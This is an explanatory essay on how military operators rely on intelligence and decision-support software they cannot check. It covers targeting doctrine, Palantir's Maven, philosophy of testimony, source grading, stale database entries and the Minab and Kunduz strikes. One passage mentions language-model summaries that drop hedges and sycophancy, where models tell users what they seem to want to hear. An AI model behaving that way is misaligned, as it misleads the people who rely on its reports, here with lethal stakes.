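# How military operators depend on machine-generated intelligence they cannot check

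## Who sees what between the sensor and the strike

Military targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack and how to attack it. Most of this is desk work. A satellite, a drone or an informant supplies the first information. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders then work on it, often far from the place it describes, before a crew launches a weapon. The steps from the first information to the decision to attack form the targeting chain, which many soldiers call the kill chain. The US Army's targeting manual lists 26 roles in this chain, as Pfaff notes in *Fighting with Data* (2026), a monograph from the US Army War College.

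An operator, in the broad sense, is anyone who acts on what the chain delivers, from the weapons crew to the commander. Very few operators see the target themselves. The rest base their beliefs about it on reports from other people or machines, and cannot examine the reasons behind those reports. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence. It is ordinary, as when a surgeon operates on the basis of a laboratory result. In targeting, though, an error can kill people before anyone discovers it, and software now does much of the work between the observation and the decision.

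Three other terms describe how well such a chain carries information. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, when it was obtained and what has been done to it since. Interoperability is the ability of systems, units or allies to exchange information and understand it in the same way, so two headquarters that can send each other files but mean different things by "confirmed" are only partly interoperable. Redundancy is a second, separate way of obtaining the information or doing the task if the first fails.

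### One photograph, followed to the launch

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' manual on targeting, describes the chain from sensor to strike in detail. Like all doctrine, it describes how staffs should work. In an invented example, a satellite photographs a walled compound with two long sheds near a port, and an informant reports that missile parts go in at night.

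The informant saw crates, if he was there and is telling the truth. Nobody further along the chain will see as much. The satellite recorded roofs, a wall and some lorries.

An imagery analyst sees the photograph directly and can count the lorries, but the photograph doesn't show what is in the sheds. The claim that they hold missile parts comes from the informant, through whoever wrote his report, and the analyst combines it with the image to say what the compound is for. The analyst is probably the person in the chain best placed to check this, since, given time, they can consult older images, a new satellite pass and colleagues at other agencies.

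The statement then becomes a database entry. US regional commands keep databases of targets that relate to their war plans, and their staff open an electronic target folder for each potential target. The folder is a set of web pages and links in a central repository, filed under an identification code. It holds intelligence on the site along with planning and legal information. The Joint Chiefs expect commands to keep this material continuously up to date. From this point on, most people who deal with the compound work from the folder. They can go back to the photograph and its date if the folder records the provenance. Otherwise, they have only a category and a set of coordinates.

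A decision-support system may then combine the entry with other data and show the compound as a symbol on a map or a line in a ranked list. The user can get from there to the photograph only if the software has kept the link and the user has time to open it.

The targeteer, a specialist who prepares targets and matches weapons to them, adds detail in three stages, each with a minimum set of data that the folder must contain. Some of this work is direct and exact. Certified analysts measure the coordinates of the points where the weapons should land. Computer models predict the damage from the building's size, shape and hardness and the angle at which the weapon falls. Trained staff also estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property. But the targeteer receives someone else's conclusion about what the building is for, and the damage calculation works the same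 way if that conclusion is wrong and the sheds hold furniture.

Vetting is meant to catch that kind of mistake. Intelligence agencies check again whether the staff have correctly described what a target does, but the step is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both civilian and military uses. They advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. This is a sensible way to ration experts, but it means that the agencies re-examine the targets somebody already doubts, and an error that nobody suspects can go unchecked.

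Next, a board validates the target by confirming that it fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may open fire). The target then goes on a list, with or without restrictions on how forces may attack it. Staffs keep a separate no-strike list of places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The no-strike list needs constant updating for the same reason the folders do.

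The lawyer, who in US forces is a staff judge advocate, advises on whether the attack would be lawful. That often depends on what the enemy is using the building for now, and the lawyer has no separate view of the compound. The lawyer can read the folder and ask how old the newest image is and who says the building is being used that way. Those may be the most useful questions anyone asks in the process, but the answers come from the same intelligence staff.

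The commander sees an even shorter version of the evidence. Targeteers condense the folders into target briefs, planners prepare a briefing on the recommended plan, and the commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list. The commander can query any single entry, order a new photograph or take the target off the list, but doing so for every entry would be much harder. If considerable time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns. Their vetting replies are meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear, but they do not bind the commander. According to the Joint Chiefs, vetting does not reduce the risk of a strike or make the agencies share it. The commander therefore bears all the risk of a decision based on a summary of the evidence.

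The launch crew receives an order that names the target and the weapon. A crew firing a cruise missile from a ship can check that the order is genuine and that it has entered the right coordinates, but it cannot see the compound. A pilot with a camera under the aircraft can see more and might notice children's bicycles by the wall, but cannot tell what is in a shed from a few seconds over its roof.

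### Targets from a list and targets that turn up

The compound in this example is a deliberate target because staff knew of it beforehand and planned the attack. Doctrine distinguishes deliberate targets from dynamic ones, which emerge or become urgent during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Some dynamic targets are surprises. Others already have a folder and a place on a list, but nobody had selected them for that day.

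A target is dynamic when there isn't time to put it into the air tasking order, the plan that assigns aircraft to missions. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against assuming that dynamic targets are vehicles and the others are buildings. Planners can include most mobile targets in the order, and a building that someone discovers at noon may be a dynamic target.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out six steps for dynamic targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor detects something, and other sensors then confirm what it is and where. At this point the staff must reach positive identification, which means identifying the object from observed characteristics such as its appearance, its electronic emissions or its answer to IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which queries an aircraft and reads the coded reply. Somebody keeps watching the object while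 others check the restrictions, estimate the collateral damage and choose a weapon. The intelligence must meet the same standards as for deliberate targets, but the staff may know the object in less detail when they strike.

Targeting errors therefore tend to arise differently for deliberate and dynamic targets. Planners have had time for measurement, legal advice and a board meeting on a deliberate target, but the observation they rely on may be years old. With a dynamic target, the observation is minutes old and somebody may still be watching, but there is little background to help interpret it. An operator can plainly see a man carrying a long object, but may be unable to tell whether it is a rocket launcher or a length of pipe before he goes indoors.

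The chain is shortest when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon. Its crew can detect, identify and attack with much less coordination and depends less on other people's reports than anyone in the earlier example did, but it also has the fewest people to contradict it.

Planned targets pass through the same six steps on the day of the attack, when staff should ask whether the target still matters and whether they have its location right. The purpose by then is to confirm earlier decisions, though staff may change or cancel them. Anyone who only compares the order with the target folder will find that they agree even if the folder is wrong, so someone has to look at the place again to discover the error. How US crews and controllers handle this in practice is only partly public, because ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022),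 the services' detailed shared handbook, is under restricted distribution.

### What the software does

A decision-support system gathers, sorts or interprets data and offers a recommendation that a person may accept or reject. It differs from software that steers a missile in its last seconds or keeps a swarm of drones in formation. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed mainly American products and sorted their uses into three types:

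| Type | Typical tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Situational awareness | Mapping friendly and enemy forces; spotting unusual ship movements; summarising news coverage |
| Planning and execution | Selecting targets and pairing them with weapons; planning resupply; generating courses of action |
| Prediction | Warning of preparations for war; forecasting unrest; estimating whether a plan will succeed |

Real products cut across these types. A tool that a vendor sells for mapping the battlefield may also propose plans and forecast their results.

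The software behind the screens performs a handful of basic operations. Fusing data means combining feeds by place and time, so that a radar track, a radio signal and a photograph appear as one object. This helps a great deal if they do belong to the same object. In labelling, a model trained on many example images marks a shape in a new image as a lorry or a tank. Such models can do badly in conditions unlike those they were trained on; Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to recognise flooded buildings from pictures of Houston and would not necessarily work in Germany. Ranking means putting candidate targets in order by criteria that somebody has set or the software has derived from data. Vendors also advertise large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for drafting briefings and reports.

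How far an operator can check the result depends on what the software is doing. Pfaff points out that if the software labels an object as a tank, a person can look at the sensor data and see whether it is one. A proposed course of action can't be checked this way, because nobody can know in advance whether it will work. An assessment of what the enemy intends falls somewhere in between, because it usually rests on incomplete information. When the software ranks targets, an operator can examine the one at the top of the list and still not know which targets were placed too low.

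*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between systems that process intelligence and systems that nominate targets. It also traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on decision trees that experts built by hand. A patient officer could, in principle, follow such a tree from question to answer. Developers now mostly train the systems on data, and what a system has learned is not a list of rules that anyone could read.

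The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, does several of these jobs at once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, it combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture and lets users coordinate operations on the same screen, from targeting to command and control. Officials told the newspaper that Maven is now at the center of the chain, between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. In the invented example, the compound's folder would be one of a great many items that feed the picture. A symbol on the screen may not show whether it is based on a dozen inputs or a single old entry.

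Some staff at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The officials could not explain where the expectation came from. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that the company is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. One anonymous person familiar with the matter said Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these have already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures.

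### Dependence before AI

All of this predates machine learning. During the 1990s the US armed forces increasingly linked sensors, headquarters and weapons through data networks, so the person watching no longer had to be in the same country as the person deciding. The division between deliberate and dynamic targeting is also older than today's tools. Staffs spoke of "planned" and "immediate" targeting until an earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* replaced a January 2002 text and introduced the current names.

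By 2018, commanders in the field routinely relied on agencies at home, as that year's manual describes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplied imagery analysis and outlines of facilities, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency modeled how a cloud of chemicals would spread, and another regional command might build the target folders or measure the coordinates. Even without AI, officers were already acting on the conclusions of people they would never meet.

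Pfaff borrows an even older case from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard ship. One person takes a bearing, another plots it, and the chart and instruments do part of the work. Together, the crew and its tools establish the ship's position, which no sailor could have determined alone. Military staffs have long worked this way.

In Pfaff's account, AI changes who assembles the intelligence picture. Machines take over much of the sorting and matching that staff used to do by hand, and people spend their time deciding what the result means and how much risk to accept. He regards this as a gain but warns that operators may lose track of how the system reaches its conclusions, and so fail to notice when one does not fit the situation. A staff officer who receives a finished picture of a compound has to be told which of the reports behind it were vague or old, which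 they would have learned by piecing the reports together themselves.

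## When it is reasonable to rely on a report one cannot check

The staff officer who receives a finished picture of the compound believes that the sheds hold missile parts. A short argument suggests that this belief is unreasonable:

1. A belief is justified only if the believer has good reasons for it or good grounds for trusting its source.
2. An operator cannot examine the reasons behind a system's output.
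3. In action, the operator cannot assess the system as a source either.
4. So the operator's belief in the output is unjustified.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks operators are sometimes right to believe such outputs has to find a false premise. The argument isn't specific to computers, and if it is sound, much of what staffs did with paper files was also unjustified. It covers only whether operators should believe the outputs, not whether they are responsible for acting on that belief, which the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven has written about.

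### Good reasons at second hand

Some philosophers would object to letting trust in a source replace evidence of one's own. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person with no evidence for a claim can still rationally believe it if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has such evidence. This holds even if the person lacks the training or talent to carry out the inquiry and could not understand the evidence. People in a complex society together know far more than any one of them can check, so if rational belief required one's own evidence, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

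His example from particle physics resembles a targeting chain. The report of one experiment had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then searched more than two million pictures for the 47 events they wanted. No participant could have done this alone, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article.

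Hardwig therefore accepts that B cannot examine A's reasons, but denies that this makes B irrational. He also points out that B's reasons are evidence about A and add nothing to the evidence for the claim. The lawyer and the commander do not strengthen the case that the sheds hold missile parts by accepting it. The chain of reliance must also end with someone who has the evidence. For the compound, that is the informant who reported seeing crates. If he made them up, everyone after him may have behaved reasonably and still be wrong.

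Hardwig also argues that a layperson who recognises an expert should normally defer. The layperson may refuse if, for example, the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Otherwise the layperson may raise objections but must let the experts judge them. This is good advice for a company commander who doubts an analyst's reading of a blurred image. It is much less suited to the pilot who notices children's bicycles by the wall, because the pilot is not a layperson about what is there now. The analyst is better at reading images, but the pilot has newer evidence, which would be lost if the pilot simply deferred.

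Hardwig's defence also requires B to have good reasons to believe that A did the work. A patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, which means relying on more experts but provides some grounds for trust. Someone reading a category and coordinates in a database may not know who A is or whether A looked at anything.

### Trust by default

Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer must know about a speaker before believing what the speaker says. Reductionists hold that testimony (information someone accepts because a source says so) needs independent support, such as evidence that the speaker has usually been right. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may accept testimony unless something counts against it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats Tyler Burge and Richard Foley as representative anti-reductionists.

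Their main motive is that nobody seems able to meet the stricter demand. Children learn from other people long before they could have checked enough statements to establish that people are usually right, and adults have checked only a tiny share of what they believe. Goldman isn't sure the demand is hopeless, though he doesn't press the point. A small child often sees both a cat and the adult who is looking at it and talking about it, which is some evidence that people talk about things they are in a position to know.

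If Burge and Foley are right, the sceptical argument starts from a false premise, because an operator can reasonably trust a source without positive grounds, provided there are no grounds for distrusting it. How much this helps depends on how often operators find grounds for distrust. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes, who hears somebody nearby call out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver is justified in believing the speaker until the driver looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Philosophers call such a discovery a defeater, because it removes the justification for a belief, even if the belief is true.

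Operators in a war already know of many potential defeaters, such as false signals from enemies, outdated database entries and informants who sell made-up stories. Permission to believe a report "unless something counts against it" is therefore of little use to them, because something often does. As Goldman notes, it doesn't help at all when two sources contradict each other, since the hearer has the same default permission to believe each and cannot believe both.

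### What an outsider can find out about a source

Goldman's own question is how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
- signs of interests and biases
- track records

Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments, because they usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. They can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which Goldman counts as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He warns against mistaking speed and polish for mastery. A well-coached witness has both, and so does software that writes fluent prose on any subject.

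Agreement supports a report only if the people who agree might have noticed a mistake. Goldman shows this with Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds on a claim by the chance of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst labels 80% of military sites and 20% of civilian sites as military. The ratio is four, so when the analyst labels a site military, even odds become four to one, a probability of 80%. If a second, equally accurate analyst works separately and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to one, or about 94%. If the second analyst copies the first, the odds stay at four to one.

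Partial copying can be just as worthless. Someone who goes along with the first analyst 40% of the time, regardless of whether the claim is true, adds nothing by agreeing. A second analyst's opinion helps only if they are more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Credentials have a similar weakness, because an examiner who shares a candidate's mistakes will not notice them.

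A source's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An operator has the same kind of reason to ask whether a system's accuracy figures come from its vendor, or whether an informant is paid for each report.

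Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of an expert's reliability. Most people can't check how an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. A novice can therefore learn who tends to be right without learning any astronomy. Targeting offers fewer such opportunities. Observers can check a forecast that a ship will sail on Tuesday, but they may never learn what was in a shed that a missile destroyed. A source can therefore be used many times and still have very few known successes.

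The claim that operators cannot assess their sources in action is therefore only partly right. Nobody investigates an analyst's credentials during a missile warning, but an operator can already have grounds for trust. Testers can measure a system beforehand, and a unit can record which feeds were wrong. If the operator learns the results before going into action, the sceptical argument fails. If nobody did that work or told the operator about it, the argument is hard to answer.

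### A witness or a thermometer

Hardwig and Goldman wrote about human sources. A machine might be a different kind of source, more like a thermometer than a nurse. The difference matters because permission to believe by default, if there is any, covers what other people say and not instrument readings.

Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, summarises the orthodox view, which treats chatbots as instruments like thermometers rather than as testifiers. On this view, a speaker testifies only if they believe the statement and intend to communicate it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, gives the example of recorded railway station announcements, which sound like a person making statements but which the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls "fake testimony". Freiman finds that the orthodox view also assumes a testifier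 must be answerable for what they say, whereas people blame a computer's false output on its programmer or user. It further assumes that a testifier must be able to betray trust, while a machine can only fail to work.

Fricker grants that a passenger who learns that the voice is automated still has the same basis for believing the train times. So an output can be worth believing even if it isn't testimony. Other philosophers have tried to loosen the definition of testimony. Jennifer Lackey counts a communication as testimony if either the speaker reasonably intends it to convey the information or the hearer reasonably takes it as doing so. The second condition seems to admit chatbots, although Lackey reserves testimony for persons. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that strike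 the hearer as similar to a person's.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much in deciding when people should believe a machine. He suggests reasoning about the system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, and keeping track of where the two differ.

This is probably the most useful approach for an operator, and the argument about intention points to one difference between a human spotter and a classifier (software that sorts objects into categories). An unsure spotter can keep quiet, say "I think" or call back with a correction, and knows that somebody may ask about the report later. A classifier can indicate uncertainty only in the ways its designers provided. If they gave it no category for "something else", it will put an unfamiliar kind of vehicle into one of its existing categories.

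Many military outputs also combine testimony and measurement. A database entry that an analyst typed years ago is still that analyst's testimony when software displays it next to live radar data. The operator may need to question the reliability of the person behind one symbol and of the equipment behind another, even though the symbols look alike.

### A process that is usually right

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) offers a theory that does not depend on whether anyone is testifying. It concerns computer simulations with more steps than a person could follow. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who cannot access or survey all the steps that justify its result. If justification required surveying them all, scientists could justifiably believe the results of few of their own simulations.

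Durán and Formanek's alternative is computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapted this from an older theory by Goldman, who used an espresso machine as an example. A bad machine may make a good cup by luck, but a reliable one is more likely to make the next cup good too. Goldman's theory did not require the drinker to know that the machine was reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter and expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods that show a simulation to be reliable.

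Those reasons can come from four places:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result.
- **A history of use,** including the failures.
- **Expert knowledge,** which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself.

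Each check may depend on another process that also needs checking, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

If they are right, an operator can be justified in relying on an output without examining the reasons behind it, provided other people have tested the process that produced it. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that no one with a stake in a computational system can simply assume its results are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

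Even a good test result may support less than it appears to. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard performance measure across more than 1,850 photographs. Durán reads this as about 95% correct, but the measure is the chance that the network ranks a random criminal above a random non-criminal. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

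Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their face. The network could sort those photographs, but its accuracy score alone did not support their conclusion. He adds that developers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings, so he wants evidence from outside the algorithm, such as scientific standards and the scrutiny of other experts.

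Plans and forecasts are even harder to assess. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Even the outcome may therefore be poor evidence of whether the system that recommended the plan is reliable.

### New conditions and enemy deception

A process is reliable only under certain conditions, so a model trained on floods in Houston may fail in Germany. The operator may get no warning, because the software can display its labels in the same format and with the same percentages in both places.

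An enemy can choose the conditions in which a system operates, or fake its data. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank aiming at a building that is a lawful target. A surveillance feed that is usually reliable shows people walking in front of it. The enemy has secretly taken over the feed and faked the images of people, but real civilians happen to be walking past at that moment. The soldier's belief that people are there is true, and the feed's past reliability supports it, but the soldier is right only by luck.

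Devitt applies the philosopher Robert Nozick's test of whether a person would still have held a belief if it had been false. The soldier would have, since the fake feed would have shown civilians even if the street had been empty. That mistake would have protected people who weren't there, but a fake feed could also hide real people.

A good track record cannot rule out that an enemy has got into the system. It may even make an attack more likely, because an enemy gains most by faking the feed that operators trust most. So operators also need to ask whether the output would look any different if the system had been compromised. To find out, they need a source of information the enemy hasn't reached, which might be as simple as the view through a tank's own sights.

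Devitt also describes a drone that normally relies on its own image classifier, a human operator and confirmation from other intelligence to identify a target. If it loses communications and has only its own camera and software left, it may have to withdraw, because the case for attacking rested on the combination, even though the classifier works as well as before. Commanders can decide in advance which checks must be working before anyone acts on an output.

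### Four reports and what to ask about them

The following cases are invented, but they show how the answers to a few questions can change what an operator has reason to believe.

A spotter on the radio reports two lorries with rocket launchers behind a farmhouse. This is ordinary testimony, and the operator can ask where the spotter is, whether the lorries are in view now, and exactly what is visible. If the spotter describes tubes on a frame and men unloading crates, the operator learns what the spotter saw and called "rocket launchers". If the answer is "a farmer told us this morning", the spotter is only passing on someone else's claim. The operator should also stop relying on the report if the map shows a hill between the spotter and the farmhouse. A wrong reply to an authentication challenge is worse, because it raises the possibility that the speaker is the enemy.

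**A radar track** is closer to a thermometer reading, because its position and speed normally come from echoes off a real object. The operator can ask when the last echo arrived and whether another radar has detected the same object. Tracking software can keep moving a symbol along its predicted path for a while after the echoes stop, so the symbol may show only where the aircraft is expected to be. The operator needs to ask separately about the identity shown next to the symbol, which may come from an IFF reply, a flight plan or a colleague who typed it in.

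An operator should trust the reported position less if the last echo is old or if a second radar covering the area detects nothing there. The operator should also doubt a confident label of "enemy" if it is based only on the aircraft's failure to answer IFF, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't answer either.

When a system labels a vehicle "hostile, 92%", the number looks precise, but it could be a score that nobody has compared with real outcomes, or the share of test images that the system labelled correctly. The operator will probably take it for the chance that this vehicle is hostile, which can be very different from either.

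Suppose the system correctly labels 92% of hostile vehicles and 92% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 vehicles on a road are hostile, it labels 460 of them and 40 harmless ones "hostile", so the label is right 92% of the time. If only 50 of the 1,000 are hostile, the same system labels 46 of them and 76 harmless ones "hostile", so the label is right only 38% of the time.

The operator could therefore ask how often vehicles with this label and this score turned out to be hostile in a place like this one. The percentage means very little if nobody knows, or if the testers used a desert range where half the vehicles were enemy models. The operator could also ask what "hostile" meant when people labelled the training images. A person can confirm a gun mount from the picture, but the picture may not show whose side the driver is on. If the developers gave the label to every pickup truck with a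 gun mount, the software has identified a type of vehicle, and somebody still has to find out who is using it.

**A language model's summary** can change what a person wrote and still look like testimony. Suppose an analyst reported that, according to one untested source, missile parts may have reached the compound in March. The commander's summary reads "Missile parts reached the compound in March." The commander could ask which sentence in the report supports this, how the intelligence staff graded the source, and whether the summary omits any contrary evidence.

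A commander can check a model's summary against the original report or ask the analyst. Asking the model whether it is sure only produces more text from the same process, and Bell mentions the added problem of sycophancy, in which such models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If no sentence in the report supports the summary, the commander no longer has grounds to rely on it. If the sentence contains a "may" that the model dropped, the summary needs correcting. If nobody can find the report, the commander cannot tell who made the claim. But the report is often easy to open, and a commander who has time to read it and doesn't has a weaker excuse for relying on an unchecked claim than a radar operator who cannot see the aircraft.

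## How a report loses its source, date and doubts

A commander can open the report behind a summary only if the screen still shows where to find it. Often it doesn't, because each person who handles a report shortens it for the next reader, usually for a good reason.

Suppose that the informant in the invented example saw crates going into the compound near the port, and that a guard told him what was in them. His account might then change like this:

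| Stage | Wording | What has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informant, 9 March | "I saw men carry long crates into the north shed on two nights. A guard told me they were missile parts." | |
| Handler's report, 12 March | "A new source saw crates enter the north shed. He understands that they hold missile parts." | The guard |
| Analyst's assessment, 20 April | "The compound is probably a store for missile parts," with an endnote | The crates and the new source, unless the reader looks up the endnote |
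| Version for wider release, 2 May | "The compound is probably a store for missile parts." | The endnote |
| Database entry, 15 May | Category: missile storage | "Probably" |
| Map | A red symbol | All the dates |

The handler's "he understands" is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the informant looked inside a crate. The analyst leaves out the crates because readers want to know what the compound is for. The agency removes the endnote because an enemy who learned about the two nights and the north shed might identify the informant. Whoever fills in the database has to choose from a list of categories, and "probably missile storage" isn't on it. The map omits dates because putting one beside each of several hundred symbols would make it unreadable.

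By May the entry could carry any of several dates. The most important is the night the informant saw the crates, and it is also the easiest to lose. If a clerk corrects the spelling of the port's name three years later, the "last updated" field may show the date of that correction. The entry then looks recent, although nobody has checked the sheds since the night of the sighting.

Nobody can tell from the label "missile storage" how doubtful the original report was, because the label is the same whether it came from a guard's remark or from an inspector who opened the crates.

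### A letter for the source, a number for the claim

Many armed forces, including those of NATO countries, try to preserve some of this doubt with a two-character grade. The letter rates the source from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that cannot be judged. The number rates the information, with 1 for information that other sources confirm, 2 for probably true, 3 for possibly true, 4 for doubtful, 5 for improbable and 6 for information that cannot be judged. The two ratings are separate because a dishonest source can tell the truth and an honest one can be mistaken.

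The handler might give the report on the compound a grade of F3, which means that the source is untested and the claim is possibly true. That is much more informative than a red symbol. But the single grade covers two claims, and the informant saw the crates himself but only heard about the missile parts. The grade also has no date, so a report graded B2 this year will still be marked B2 in seven years, even if the site or the source has changed.

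Software can lose or misread the grade. A program that extracts names and places from text may treat "F3" as stray characters. One that stores the grades as a scale from best to worst will rank F below E, and so treat a source of unknown reliability as worse than one known to be unreliable. When a program merges two reports on the same building, somebody has to decide which grade the merged record gets. Developers can fix all of these problems, but only if they know what the characters mean.

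### What the American standards require

In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the intelligence agencies and issues directives on how they write. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, contains nine standards for analysts' work. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether it is still current. They must also keep information apart from assumptions and judgements, consider other explanations, and tell readers when a judgement has changed. To express likelihood they have to use one of two fixed sets of terms:

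| Term | Alternative | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Dropping these words can change a conclusion considerably. Suppose it is likely that missile parts reached the compound and, if they did, likely that they are still there. The chance that they are there now is the product of the two, between 0.55 × 0.55 and 0.80 × 0.80, or 30% to 64%. Two steps that are each "likely" can lead to a conclusion that ODNI's table calls "unlikely". A reader cannot see this in a database that records each step as a plain fact.

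Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well supported the judgement is. A paper from the National Intelligence University, with information up to April 2019, gives an example with invented countries. An analyst can sensibly have moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain while admitting low confidence in that judgement.

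ODNI's 2007 version of the standards required confidence levels without defining them, and the agencies adopted different criteria. According to the National Intelligence University, analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in most products. Sentences that mixed confidence with likelihood also confused senior readers, so since 2015 ODNI has prohibited analysts from putting the two in the same sentence. The current version still doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence.

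Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences helps people who read the whole paragraph. But software that extracts one sentence at a time can copy "the compound is probably a missile store" and omit the next sentence, "we have low confidence in this judgement".

ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), requires a numbered endnote for each judgement that depends on a source. The endnote must name the originator, give the date of publication and let an authorised reader find the original. Either the text or the endnote must also briefly describe the source's quality. ODNI strongly encourages a summary of all the sources, including which of them corroborate or contradict each other.

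An analyst who follows all this leaves a good trail, but there are several ways for it to break off before it reaches the operator:

- **Scope.** ODNI's definition of an analytic product includes databases, but the sourcing rules apply only to the product types that agencies put on a central list. A target database may not be on it.
- **Date.** The endnote gives the date of publication. Analysts must add the date of the information itself only if the two differ significantly.
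- **Release.** Agencies change or remove the sourcing in versions for wider circulation if secrecy requires it.
- **Urgency.** In a crisis or a time-sensitive operation, analysts can send the product out first and reissue it with full sourcing up to 30 days later. The strike may well have happened by then.
- **Storage.** For a source such as a telephone conversation, the agency must normally keep a record for at least one year. The record may be gone when somebody questions an old entry.

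Endnotes also cause problems for software. Many programs cut documents into short passages before searching or summarising them, which may leave a claim and its raised "4" in one passage and the note in another. A person can turn to the end of the document, but a program can find the note only if it has kept the link between the two.

### How quickly entries go out of date

Even a perfectly sourced entry becomes less reliable with age, because armies move out of buildings and other people move in. To illustrate how much this can matter, a simple calculation assumes that 2% of sites change use each year, which is not a measured rate.

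A site then has a 98% chance of staying the same for one year and a 0.98⁷, or about 87%, chance of staying the same for seven. A seven-year-old entry therefore has about a 13% chance of being wrong. In a database with 1,000 such entries, about 130 would be wrong, and they would look the same on the screen as the other 870.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. At 1% a year, about 7% of the entries would be wrong after seven years, and at 5% about 30%. The calculation also assumes that every entry was initially right, that nobody has updated it and that no site has gone back to its old use. If an analyst was only 70% sure at the start, the chance that the entry is right after seven years at the 2% rate falls to about 61%.

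Assuming that entries go out of date at a constant rate probably understates the number of errors in the database. An army that expects an attack may empty its depots within days, so many entries may go out of date just before somebody uses them. Not every error is dangerous. If an entry describes an ammunition store as a barracks, it is wrong, but the site is still military. The worst case is a building that civilians have taken over, as with the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

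### Kunduz, September 2009

A report can also lose its source and its doubts within hours, even when no database is involved. This happened one night near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, when a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers, largely on the word of one informant. The European Court of Human Rights set out the events in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021).

Insurgents hijacked the tankers on 3 September and killed one of the drivers. The tankers then got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from the German base, and the insurgents enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel. At around 8 p.m. an informant told the base about the hijacking. An aircraft found the tankers shortly after midnight, and its infrared video showed them with several other vehicles and a large number of people.

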